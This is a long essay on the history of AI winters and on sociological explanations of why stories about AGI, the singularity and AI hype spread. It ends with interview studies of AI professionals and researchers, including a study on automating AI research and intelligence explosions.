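The usual explanation for a winter in the 1970s begins with Sir James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician known for his work on fluids. He surveyed AI in 1972 at the request of Brian Flowers, who headed the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. The council published his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in 1973. In it, Lighthill promised only to describe how the field appeared "to a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion.

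Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, the bridge between them, was a general science of machine intelligence and included much of the work on robots. He supported A and C but saw little future for B. He made an exception for SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that could converse about a table of toy blocks, but warned that "One swallow does not make a summer".

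Historians differ over how free Lighthill was to reach a different conclusion. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy, reviewing Lighthill's survey, thought it was meant to help the council decide on requests for AI grants. Haigh goes much further and writes that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), which draws on Lighthill's own papers, is more cautious. Agar finds that the council gave "a preliminary steer" to an apparently independent report, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes that steer as quite a strong one. Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Both explanations could be true, since a council that hopes for a certain answer can pick a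 reviewer whose convictions already favour it.

AI work continued at Edinburgh. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill boasted that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines. Lighthill was not a neutral judge, but that autumn two other reviewers recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, so Edinburgh evidently still had a group to build on.

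It is uncertain whether Lighthill's report did any damage abroad. Haigh points to another cause of trouble in the United States. In 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about the military's power over university research, barred DARPA (formerly ARPA) from funding work without a direct military use. Congress had already placed a similar restriction on the Defense Department in 1969, before Lighthill began studying AI. These rules applied to every science the military funded, and would have limited funding for AI even if its researchers had made no promises.

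But they had promised a lot. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, said that machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations in much less than 25 years. According to Technology's Stories' *AI evolution*, ARPA "sobered up" and began to cut AI funding when such machines failed to appear. The AI scientist Hans Moravec also blamed his colleagues' promises. An official who had lost patience with AI could have used the new rules as a reason to cut its funding, so both causes may have contributed. It matters which was stronger, because modest forecasts would have protected researchers from a disappointed sponsor but not from an act of Congress.

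### Whose winter it was

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) shows how a few laboratories could suffer while the field grew. DARPA provided most of the US support for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s. It first funded mainly fundamental research at a handful of centres, chiefly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and later moved towards applied military work. According to one report that Haigh repeats, the agency spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. A cut at two or three of these centres could therefore remove a large share of the world's AI money and hardly change the number of people working on AI. There may well have been a winter in AI funding in the 1970s, but the number of people in the field boomed.

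The people at those laboratories also told the story afterwards. Haigh observes that they and their graduates were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Nearly a thousand people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, yet six of its nine invited papers came from three of the field's founders and their former students. Haigh found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, all written by people with degrees from MIT or Stanford. Even the National Research Council's chapter relied on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI research centres, and made little use of funding agencies' records. A lecturer who started a minor university's first AI course in 1975 would not have experienced a winter, and was unlikely to be asked about the period.

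The memoirs can still be accurate about their own laboratories. The Stanford Research Institute, for example, did lose its ARPA money for robots. But later summaries wrongly present the experience of a few well-funded groups as the history of a whole discipline. Haigh blames this more on online summaries than on scholarly histories.

### The collapse of expert systems

Haigh does accept that there was a winter, beginning in the late 1980s. In his column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, he traces it to expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases and corrected those that led to mistakes. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing plans. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC boasted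 that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

Governments joined in, largely because they feared Japan. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had pioneered expert systems and co-founded three companies, campaigned for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain and Europe began their own programmes. DARPA persuaded Congress to back Strategic Computing by promising direct military uses. It assumed that existing methods would work at full scale once hardware improved.

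Maintenance costs ruined the expert systems business. Companies had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but then had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Few firms could afford that, especially as the boom had driven up wages for AI specialists. DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, partly because of disappointing results and partly because of the Reagan administration's budget cuts.

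Schank had been closer to the truth than John McDermott, at least about companies. The slump was broad. In slides for his 2023 lecture *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh writes that everything in Drew McDermott's worst case had happened by 1989, which is slightly overstated because Japan's fifth-generation project continued into the 1990s. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999. Grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers most. By 2010, English-language texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

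Counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence" probably exaggerate this decline, because they miss projects that continued under other names. McDermott had been right about this renaming too. Galanos's *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* describes a 1989 plan to continue Strategic Computing in which DARPA's staff replaced the goal of "machine intelligence" with "software". Firms that automated decisions with coded rules began to call the technique "business logic".

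Universities also kept teaching AI. Haigh found no sign that they dropped AI courses, and in 1991 the ACM's model curriculum listed AI and robotics among the ten subjects that every computer science student should cover. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The winter mainly affected companies and grant-funded research in the United States and Britain.

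### How people use the story now

Researchers still use the story as McDermott did, to urge restraint. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quotes Yann LeCun, former head of AI research at Facebook, saying that winters came "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver". The article recommends "calculated silence" and hard work. LeCun's explanation fits part of the record, but it omits the act of Congress, the budget cuts and the cost of rules that took 59 people to maintain.

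Sceptics look at the same history and expect another crash. Galanos suspects that talk of a coming winter is more a rhetorical device than a description of stalled technology. On this view, AI that falls short of what was promised usually continues under other names, as it did after 1989.

Investors in 2025 and 2026 have mostly argued about whether AI share prices are a bubble. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that shares in AI-focused technology companies looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp correction had grown. Altman had told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and the following July he announced the singularity. These views are consistent, because shares can be overpriced while the technology improves quickly. A fall in prices is not by itself an AI winter.

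The clearest effects of the winter story are on vocabulary. DARPA's planners dropped "machine intelligence", many neural-network researchers avoided the AI label, and at the Austin panel a man from a large company said that his group was already trying to drop the term. There is little evidence that the story itself has changed government spending. Any caution American officials learned from the 1970s did not stop them from committing about a billion dollars to Strategic Computing in 1983, when they were responding to a different story, about falling behind Japan.

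### Whether past cycles predict anything

There are very few cases to generalise from. There was one broad slump, in two countries, and before it a set of cuts whose size nobody has properly measured. The early stages of a boom also do not show how it will end. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas that many people doubted, led to impressive prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Expert-system companies collapsed, while relational databases became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. The difference was whether ordinary customers could run the product at a reasonable cost, which has to be checked for each technology.

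AI's funding and use have also changed. According to Haigh, early AI depended so heavily on the mood of government agencies because it was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers, and had produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential. It still needs expensive computers. But in the table that closes his 2023 slides, AI has gone from mostly academic and government-funded to mostly commercial and investor-funded, and from rarely used outside the laboratory to widely used on large technology platforms. A modern slump would therefore probably start with investors and customers, and a legislature's rules on military research would matter much less.

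The sceptics' analogy is weakest on capability. The machines Simon predicted had not arrived by the 1970s, and DARPA's vehicle did not work well enough in 1987, but by 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at leading AI companies. Those companies may still have spent more than they will earn back, but that would not show that the methods had stopped working.

Even the real winter was a poor guide to which methods would succeed. Judea Pearl published his influential book on reasoning with probabilities in 1988, as the expert-systems market was failing. Neural networks, which the leading AI textbooks of the 1980s had ignored or dismissed in a couple of sentences, kept improving, though the people working on them often called their work something else. In 1996, while attendance at AI conferences was still falling, a network that Bell Labs had trained to read handwritten digits went into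 commercial cheque-reading machines.

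## Sociological explanations of why these stories take hold

Scholars and critics of the AI industry have offered five main explanations for why people who heard these stories passed them on: promises that bind innovators to their backers, plots inherited from religion, a shared ideology, commercial interest, and the effect of forecasts on behaviour. All five could operate at once, so it matters what each explanation rules out.

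### Strong and weak narratives

The intelligence explosion and the singularity are what Bory and colleagues call strong AI narratives, while weak ones are about existing systems. Both kinds can appear in public debate or in the stories people tell themselves about a machine they are using.

One of Bory and colleagues' main cases is that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 was testing a language model called LaMDA for hateful or discriminatory output. Its answers convinced him that it was sentient. When his superiors dismissed the claim, he took it to the *Washington Post*, and Google fired him. Scientists also rejected the claim, but the story spread widely. Bory and colleagues think it even advertised the model by showing that it could persuade a software engineer. Lemoine had compared LaMDA to a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. Because children grow up,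 the comparison implied that strong AI needed only time.

The AI winter is a story about weak AI, but people who tell it often judge systems by the standard of human-level intelligence. Bory and colleagues observe that critics of ChatGPT treated its distance from human intelligence as a failure. ChatGPT was a great success as software for a limited range of tasks, so this criticism makes sense only if its makers should have produced a human-level mind.

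The boundary between strong and weak moves as the technology improves. In 2024 Bory and colleagues could classify every existing system as weak. Clark's 2026 lecture to the IMF was about existing systems, but his description of AI at the frontier of science would have counted as a strong narrative two years earlier. Anyone who uses "strong" to mean "fictional" will misclassify stories like his.

### Promises that become obligations

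The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises and forecasts about a technology attract money, people and rules to it. Harro van Lente, whose 1993 study helped to found the field, described a cycle that begins when someone makes a broad promise that attracts interest. Funders, users and regulators turn the promise into specific requirements, such as a level of performance by a certain year, and compare the results with them. The promisers then strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise, and the cycle repeats. Expectations also attract allies and build "mutually binding obligations and agendas", according to a passage that Nerlich (2017) credits to van Lente and co-authors. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) draws a similar point from *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), which is that a promise brings in investment,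 talent and legitimacy, and these make it easier to keep.

People may go on telling a story that they privately doubt because their budgets and careers, and other people's, depend on it. This explanation also predicts that a promise will acquire requirements that people can check, and that allies will leave if the promisers keep missing them and offer no convincing revision. DARPA's autonomous vehicle project fits this well, since it began with a promise to Congress and ended in disappointing results.

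Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises of artificial general intelligence (AGI) escape this discipline. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at an undefined future time. Nobody can check such a promise now, so attention and investment last longer than in ordinary hype. Vague promises also survive disappointment better than narrow ones, because their makers can rename or redirect them. But at least one definition of AGI is specific enough to check. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

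A more serious objection is that researchers tend to study promises that attracted supporters. Good's call for an association on ultraintelligent machines went unanswered for thirty years. Van Lente's cycle describes how people stay committed to a promise once they support it, but it explains much less about why this promise attracted anyone when so many others did not.

### Old plots of doom and salvation

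These stories may take hold because listeners already know the plot. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares predictions about AI with apocalyptic religious writing. Early Christians expected God to end their suffering by intervening in history for the last time, overthrowing the oppressors, creating a perfect world and giving the righteous new bodies. In the hopeful version of the singularity, people suffer in bodies that age and die until accelerating technology transforms the world and lets them live on in improved or digital form. Evolution or technological progress takes the place of God. An apocalypse destroys one world and establishes another, so the same plot can support both the hopeful and the frightening versions of the story.

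The anthropologist Beth Singler has looked for these patterns among people who discuss AI. At a British conference on transhumanism, the movement to improve humans through technology, she suggested to the organisers that their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about God, which they strongly denied. She also studied the reaction on LessWrong to "Roko's basilisk", a 2010 thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes anyone who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had psychologically damaged some readers. Other members compared the thought experiment to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists, and some said they had met the idea in Sunday school.

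In a 2016 survey of LessWrong, about 84 per cent of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views, but only about 30 per cent came from families without a religion. Many of the nonreligious respondents could therefore have learned a religious story about the end of the world at home. Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore study the myth of a computer equivalent to a human mind, which requires neither God nor the end of the world. Bory and colleagues, who draw on their work, note that this myth has been present in AI research since the field began, even while researchers were building much narrower programs.

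If inherited plots help these stories spread, then versions that end in salvation or doom should spread further than versions with the same mechanism and a duller ending. The stories should also spread less in places without a strong apocalyptic tradition. The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues fits the first prediction poorly, because the intelligence explosion it describes leads to audits and reporting rules. But its readers may have paid attention because they already knew the dramatic version.

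The main weakness of the religious explanation is that resemblances are easy to find. Any forecast of enormous change will resemble either heaven or the end of the world. Warnings about nuclear weapons did too, and that danger was real. Apocalyptic stories are also about two thousand years old, so they cannot by themselves explain why the singularity became popular in the early 2000s. They better explain features of the singularity story such as its single decisive moment and its call to act before it is too late.

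### The TESCREAL genealogy

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a particular set of movements, which they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to posthuman minds and the settlement of space (the E and the C)
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon
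- rationalism, here meaning the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to try to do as much good as possible
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, states the thesis that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people avoid accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which applies the thesis to anti-Black racism, adds that fear of an apocalypse motivates believers to build AGI first rather than deterring them from building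 it. OpenAI's founders fit this pattern, because they tried to build human-level AI after writing in their 2015 launch announcement that its benefits were hard to fathom and its possible damage equally hard to imagine.

On this account, people who hold these beliefs should be unusually common among those who fund and build AGI, and holding them should make a person more likely to support building it. The second prediction is doubtful because Gebru and Torres include people in the bundle who disagree about whether to keep developing AI. Yudkowsky wants AI research halted because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. Torres replies that the two camps imagine nearly the same future. That may be true, but they would give opposite advice to a government deciding whether to allow a new AI system. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy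 Doctrine* (2025) describes longtermism as able to motivate criticism of AI or to justify pursuing AGI for the sake of humanity's future. If the same doctrine can support both positions, it doesn't explain why someone holds one rather than the other.

Torres has also said that effective altruists who work only on global poverty or animal welfare do not count as TESCREALists. This makes the label fairer but the explanation partly circular, because interest in AGI now helps define the group whose interest in AGI needs explaining.

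The other objection is that Gebru and Torres infer that ideas about AI are wrong from their origins in eugenics. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think these origins undermine the legitimacy of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Origins alone cannot undermine it, but they would matter if today's arguments still relied on a faulty premise from eugenics. One candidate, named in *Whose Safety?*, is the eugenicists' conception of IQ and intelligence. Some versions of the intelligence explosion may well rely on it, but Chalmers's version, stated in terms of programming ability, does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. The charge that AI systems harm marginalised groups also doesn't depend on where ideas about AI came from, and evidence about how those systems treat people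 can settle it.

### Who gains from talk of AGI

The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies need enormous sums for computing power, and that the promise that AGI is close gives investors a reason to keep paying. This explanation holds even if the companies don't share a philosophy. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because the prospect of a sufficiently powerful machine can justify almost any present expense or harm. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate by saying that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, the best hope is to build more data centres and let AGI solve it.

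The promise also affects who takes part in the debate. If AGI is about to transform medicine and education, people who understand AI seem better qualified than nurses or parents to plan the future of hospitals and schools. Governments can excuse inaction by saying the race will continue whatever they do. The AI Now Institute thinks that warnings of extinction have much the same effect as optimism, because they make the machines look powerful and encourage the United States to race against China.

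If commercial interest drives the story, people who sell AI should predict AGI sooner than equally well-informed people who don't, and their predictions should become bolder when they need money. The usual reply is that Turing, Good and the Singularity Institute voiced worries about AI's dangers long before OpenAI existed, and that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about them.

The AI Now Institute could answer that commercial interest explains which old ideas became prominent, whoever first had them. This is plausible, but accepting it means accepting that AGI is more than a sales pitch. Treating warnings as advertising also makes the explanation hard to test, since both optimism and alarm from a company then count as evidence for it. A better test is whether companies support restrictions that would cost them money. Senior scientists at AI companies have asked for tools to pace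 AI development, which is some evidence against the cynical view, though supporting research on such tools would cost a company much less than stopping development.

Barkett calls the commercial reading "not wrong" but incomplete. He compared two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which runs to about a thousand words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is ten times longer and far more hedged. Both men make prophecies while denying that they are prophets. They present AGI as the next stage of history, admit risks within an optimistic story, and leave readers to infer that their companies are indispensable. Competitors have good reasons to sound different from each other, so Barkett concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from the position their companies share. He adds that such essays not only serve an existing interest but also help to make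 a chief executive a recognised steward of humanity's future. Two essays are thin evidence, however, and Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance.

### Forecasts that change the future

A description or forecast is performative when it helps bring about what it describes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, illustrates performativity with the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail, withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. The sociologists Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie extended the idea to economic models that help create the markets they describe. A forecast of AGI might work the same way if it persuades investors to buy the computers that make AGI possible. Each advance would then make the forecast more credible, so performativity could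 also strengthen the story's hold.

Forecasts can also be self-defeating. Jedlička criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from a passive public, because people who expect to lose their jobs or freedom tend to organise. He points to hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt AI training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers. These protests are too small to stop AI, but he thinks they could grow.

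He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is near. People's responses would have to be powerful enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed, so protest or slow regulation would not be enough. This break could happen before AI reaches any technical threshold, or without it ever reaching one. It might prevent a technological singularity, or people might ignore the warnings and reach one anyway.

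The concept of a social singularity usefully separates two events that most writers treat as one, but it is hard to test. Jedlička does not say how large a response must be to qualify, and he thinks its timing and character are difficult to predict. Historians might recognise a social singularity only afterwards. A more testable claim is that investment and laws change when forecasts change, even if the technology has not. However, forecasts and technology usually change together, so it is difficult to find cases where only the forecasts changed.

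The effect of belief is also limited, because a machine's abilities, unlike a bank's survival, do not depend on people's trust. A forecast can attract funding for an attempt to build AGI, but the attempt can still fail, as Strategic Computing's vehicle did despite the program's budget.

### One forecast, five explanations

In March 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted that AI able to match humans at any task would arrive in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The five explanations imply different outcomes for such a forecast.

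| Explanation | As the forecast spreads | If 2035 passes without such a system |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Funders and ministries turn it into targets and budgets | Backers demand a revised promise, and leave if they find it unconvincing |
| Myth and religion | People forget the range of dates and remember the utopia or catastrophe | Believers choose a new date and keep the plot |
| Ideology | TESCREAL communities accept it more readily than outsiders with the same expertise | Believers keep pursuing AGI because their values still require it |
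| Commercial interest | Companies repeat it most when they are raising money | Companies drop it if another promise attracts more investment |
| Performativity | Rivals and governments act on it before any new technical result | The forecast may have provoked the opposition that caused the delay |

Some of these explanations are hard to tell apart while AI is booming. Ideology and commercial interest, for example, both predict that the leaders of AI companies will talk about AGI in 2026. A collapse in investment would distinguish them, because people with a commercial motive would change the subject, while committed believers would keep talking about AGI with less money. Yudkowsky and his donors founded the Singularity Institute during an earlier slump, the one that followed expert systems, when there was little money to be made from predicting superintelligence. Commercial interest explains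 that decision poorly, but it explains the publicity AGI has received since ChatGPT much better.

People may simply have believed Hassabis because AI systems kept improving and his forecast seemed reasonable. If so, belief should rise and fall with the evidence, including the measurements of AI-assisted research that companies began to publish in 2026. A sociological explanation is warranted when belief is stronger or weaker than the evidence supports.

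### Explaining the sceptics

Most of this literature is about why people believe in superintelligence, and much less is about why people believe that AI is hype. But several of the explanations also apply to sceptics with little change.

The sociology of expectations also applies well to critics of hype, who have begun to build their own field and held its first conference in Barcelona in September 2025. *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies* (Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves et al., 2026) has 21 authors, and Tech Policy Press' *The Hype Studies Series* (2026) presents "hype literacy" as a possible defence against inflated promises. This is also a promise that recruits allies and gives them roles, and researchers whose careers depend on exposing hype have a reason to keep finding it.

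Critics' narratives can also be performative, helping to bring about what they describe, and some critics intend this. Rehak ends his critique of AI narratives by proposing new ones in which AI is a tool that people direct and society governs. Bory and colleagues want weak narratives to be more central to public debate. Both hope that a different story will lead to different decisions. A prediction that the AI boom will collapse could help cause a collapse by frightening investors, as rumours frighten a bank's customers, and could bankrupt even a company whose software works well.

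Commercial interest explains scepticism about AI less well than it explains enthusiasm. People can make money from books about hype and from betting against technology shares, but far less than from selling AI. The religious explanation fits the story of the AI winter, with its pride, fall and returning seasons, better than it fits the plain claim that a product does not work.

The TESCREAL thesis is about believers, but anyone could use its method on sceptics. A critic might trace today's doubts to Dreyfus, whose objections in the 1970s drew on the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, a member of the Nazi party. That link would be a poor reason to reject a sceptic's argument about what a language model can do.

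## What interviews and citation networks show about expert communities

Hearing from experts makes it easier to judge explanations of why they repeat these stories. Researchers have interviewed people who work on AI, studied the forums and programmes where they meet, and mapped who writes papers with whom. Most of this evidence concerns the power to set the agenda, and it shows that agendas differ greatly from group to group.

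### AI professionals before and after ChatGPT

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed a broad range of people who work with AI. In July 2021 they used LinkedIn to find people attending AI events, and invited those whose profiles mentioned AI. They held 30 interviews that year and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen people took part both times, so there were 44 participants in total. Half lived in the United States. Most were managers, data scientists, researchers or software engineers, but the group also included a lawyer, a diplomat and a salesperson.

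To decide what to ask about, Anthis and colleagues first mapped public discussion, using 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Their software represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. It then looked for a smaller set of lists that could be combined to approximate the list for every word. Each list in this smaller set is a topic, which the researchers named after reading the words closest to it. The words closest to the Twitter topic they called "Existential Risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", so the singularity was grouped with words for both good and bad outcomes. This topic is one of more than sixty they list, including cancer, job replacement and robot vacuum cleaners.

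From the texts and interviews, they concluded that people argue about AI along three main lines:

- **Method:** whether to build AI from the top down, with rules written by experts, or from the bottom up, with data and computing power.
- **Mind:** whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker.
- **Morality:** how people should use AI, and above all whether to slow its development down or speed it up.

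The intelligence explosion is connected to the first three debates on this list, though it is not a separate debate itself. It is easier to imagine if new abilities emerge from larger systems without anyone designing them, and if an AI system can do a researcher's job. Anyone who expects it has a strong reason to care how fast development goes.

Most participants based their arguments on their own work. A data scientist distrusted bottom-up methods because models that had learned correlations instead of causes failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. A software engineer called the idea of AI as a coworker a "marketing ploy" and said he stopped listening when people used words like "catastrophic". Participants who discussed morality tended to stress either the benefits of AI or its risks.

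The clearest change between 2021 and 2023 was in how participants felt about the pace of AI. Many already found it hard to keep up in 2021, and the complaint was stronger and more common two years later. One manager who worked on AI policy joked in 2023 that he had difficulty "thinking beyond the weekend". This resembles the loss of foresight described in the singularity narrative, but participants mostly worried that their skills would go out of date. Other opinions changed less. Some participants wanted regulation in 2021, and some were disappointed in 2023 that it had not come.

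The comparison is a weak measure of change, because 14 of the 27 people interviewed in 2023 were new. The questions also changed, because interviewers took their topics from an updated version of the text analysis. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that people who attend LinkedIn events and give unpaid interviews are probably more engaged than most AI professionals.

### Researchers asked about an intelligence explosion

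Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at companies building the most advanced language models, and four had left such companies. Nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two were at non-profit organisations.

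Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected a similar path, in which AI systems first become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole projects. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, or at least speculating about one, as a natural consequence of automated research. Those two, a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student, disliked the term.

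Participants could be comfortable with the idea of explosive growth without believing it would happen. Of the 25 people interviewed, 16 doubted it on technical grounds, such as limits on computing power or data. Twenty ranked automated research among the gravest risks, so at least 11 held both views. The views are compatible because automated research could make other dangers worse, as 18 participants said it would, without causing an explosion.

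Field and colleagues' recruitment methods probably raised these numbers. Seven participants came from a literature search for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and eight from conference workshops, one of which was about models that improve themselves. The other ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, including some from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The interviewers asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, and the literature search included critics. But a researcher who thinks the subject is silly is unlikely to have published on it and has little reason to spend an hour discussing it.

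Interviewers also gave participants a definition of "intelligence explosion" when the term first came up. The paper prints two versions. In one, each AI system builds a better successor faster than the last, which produces exponential growth and eventually needs no human help. In the other, which is attached to the interview questions, growth is explosive and "beyond our comprehension". A researcher could accept the first and reject the second, because exponential growth can be predictable, while growth that nobody can comprehend is closer to a singularity.

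Defining the term helped ensure that participants were discussing roughly the same thing. But it weakens another of the paper's findings, that participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" in similar ways, since the interviewers had told them what one of the terms meant. The order of the questions may also have influenced participants. Interviewers asked whether they had read *AI 2027*, and summarised the scenario for those who did not know it, before asking whether they expected an intelligence explosion. The interviews therefore show how researchers respond to the story when someone presents it to them. To learn how many would bring it up themselves, interviewers would have to start with a general question about the future of AI, without mentioning the story.

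Small differences between the paper's counts mean little. The first author alone devised the interview categories, and the AI model Claude sorted participants by their positions on four questions, including how serious they thought the risk was. The abstract lists concentration of power among the concerns participants raised most often, but according to the results section, it came up in only six interviews.

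### The divide between companies and universities

All seven researchers at the leading AI companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves. One was impressed that the company's leaders brought up the dangers unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. Most of the seven saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student said academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

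Not everyone fitted the pattern. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a company researcher expected gradual change that people could observe as it happened.

Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Some company researchers said they had seen progress from the inside, and that successive arguments for why it would stop had turned out to be wrong. Others thought believers were more likely to join the companies in the first place. Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and so have reasons to exaggerate. Another explanation was that academics remember decades of broken promises and that universities reward people for finding fault.

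If the evidence convinced people at the companies, they should remain convinced after they leave, but if commercial pressure did, their confidence should fade. The four former employees in the study had mixed views about how clear the path was, but four people are too few to show which explanation is right. A better test would be to interview the same researchers before and after they change jobs.

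Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative, but they are relevant to the religious explanation of these stories. A professor in China said that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. This fits the prediction that the story should spread less where apocalyptic religion has had less influence. But participants described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain, which have long Christian traditions. They contrasted both countries with Silicon Valley, whose companies and investors may explain the difference better than religion does.

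The divide may have narrowed by September 2026, when scientists from both sides wrote their joint paper for policymakers.

### British specialists and the pressure to promise

Sceptical academics still had to make promises. Between 2017 and 2020, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh. Nineteen belonged to a single research centre run by two universities. Most of the 25 were academics, and 16 had strong links to industry.

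Many of these specialists felt that journalists, funders and famous outsiders had decided what AI was supposed to achieve, and that researchers had to adapt. An engineer who worked on construction said that reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it did not promise AI.

Another researcher described a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. She and her colleagues warned him not to promise speech recognition, because it did not yet work on children's voices. His university made him compete internally before he could apply for a grant. The reviewers, who were social scientists, wanted him to promise speech recognition because they thought the project lacked ambition without it.

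One veteran of AI defended the grand forecasts of the field's founders as "motivational statements", meant to make listeners want to join in. The sociology of expectations predicts this behaviour. He worried that politicians would take such statements literally.

Galanos also asked about AI winters, and even people who had worked through them disagreed about them. One man had taken a master's degree in AI in the early 1990s, during the second supposed winter, without noticing a shortage of money. He first heard about AI winters from Galanos. Another tried to sell investors an automated fund in 2007 and 2008, long after the expert-systems slump, and found it very difficult. A researcher who was a visiting fellow at Edinburgh in 1972 thought people exaggerated the effect of Lighthill's report, and blamed some of the damage on rivalry among the AI groups there. These memories support Haigh's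 argument that the standard history generalizes from the experience of some laboratories to the whole field.

Several specialists also discussed the possibility of another AI winter. One thought that disappointed customers could cause one, while another expected a gradual slowdown as driverless cars failed to arrive on time. Neither had happened by late 2026.

The chapter on promises uses only 14 of the interviews, mostly with researchers who had at least twenty years' experience and so were most likely to remember earlier disappointments. Nobody in the sample had inside knowledge of Silicon Valley. Galanos also discussed the history of AI with participants, and some later used what they had learned in their own teaching, so the research helped spread knowledge of that history.

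### How the AI safety community recruits and publishes

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied a community in which the intelligence explosion is a standard topic. They argue that groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four activities that hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

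They use an imaginary computer science student to illustrate how these activities connect. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums, and decides to devote her career to reducing the risks of AI. She takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. By then, the community has shaped her choice of career and her idea of what a good research question is. Forecasts of how little time remains can add urgency, and prizes can draw outsiders to work on the community's problems.

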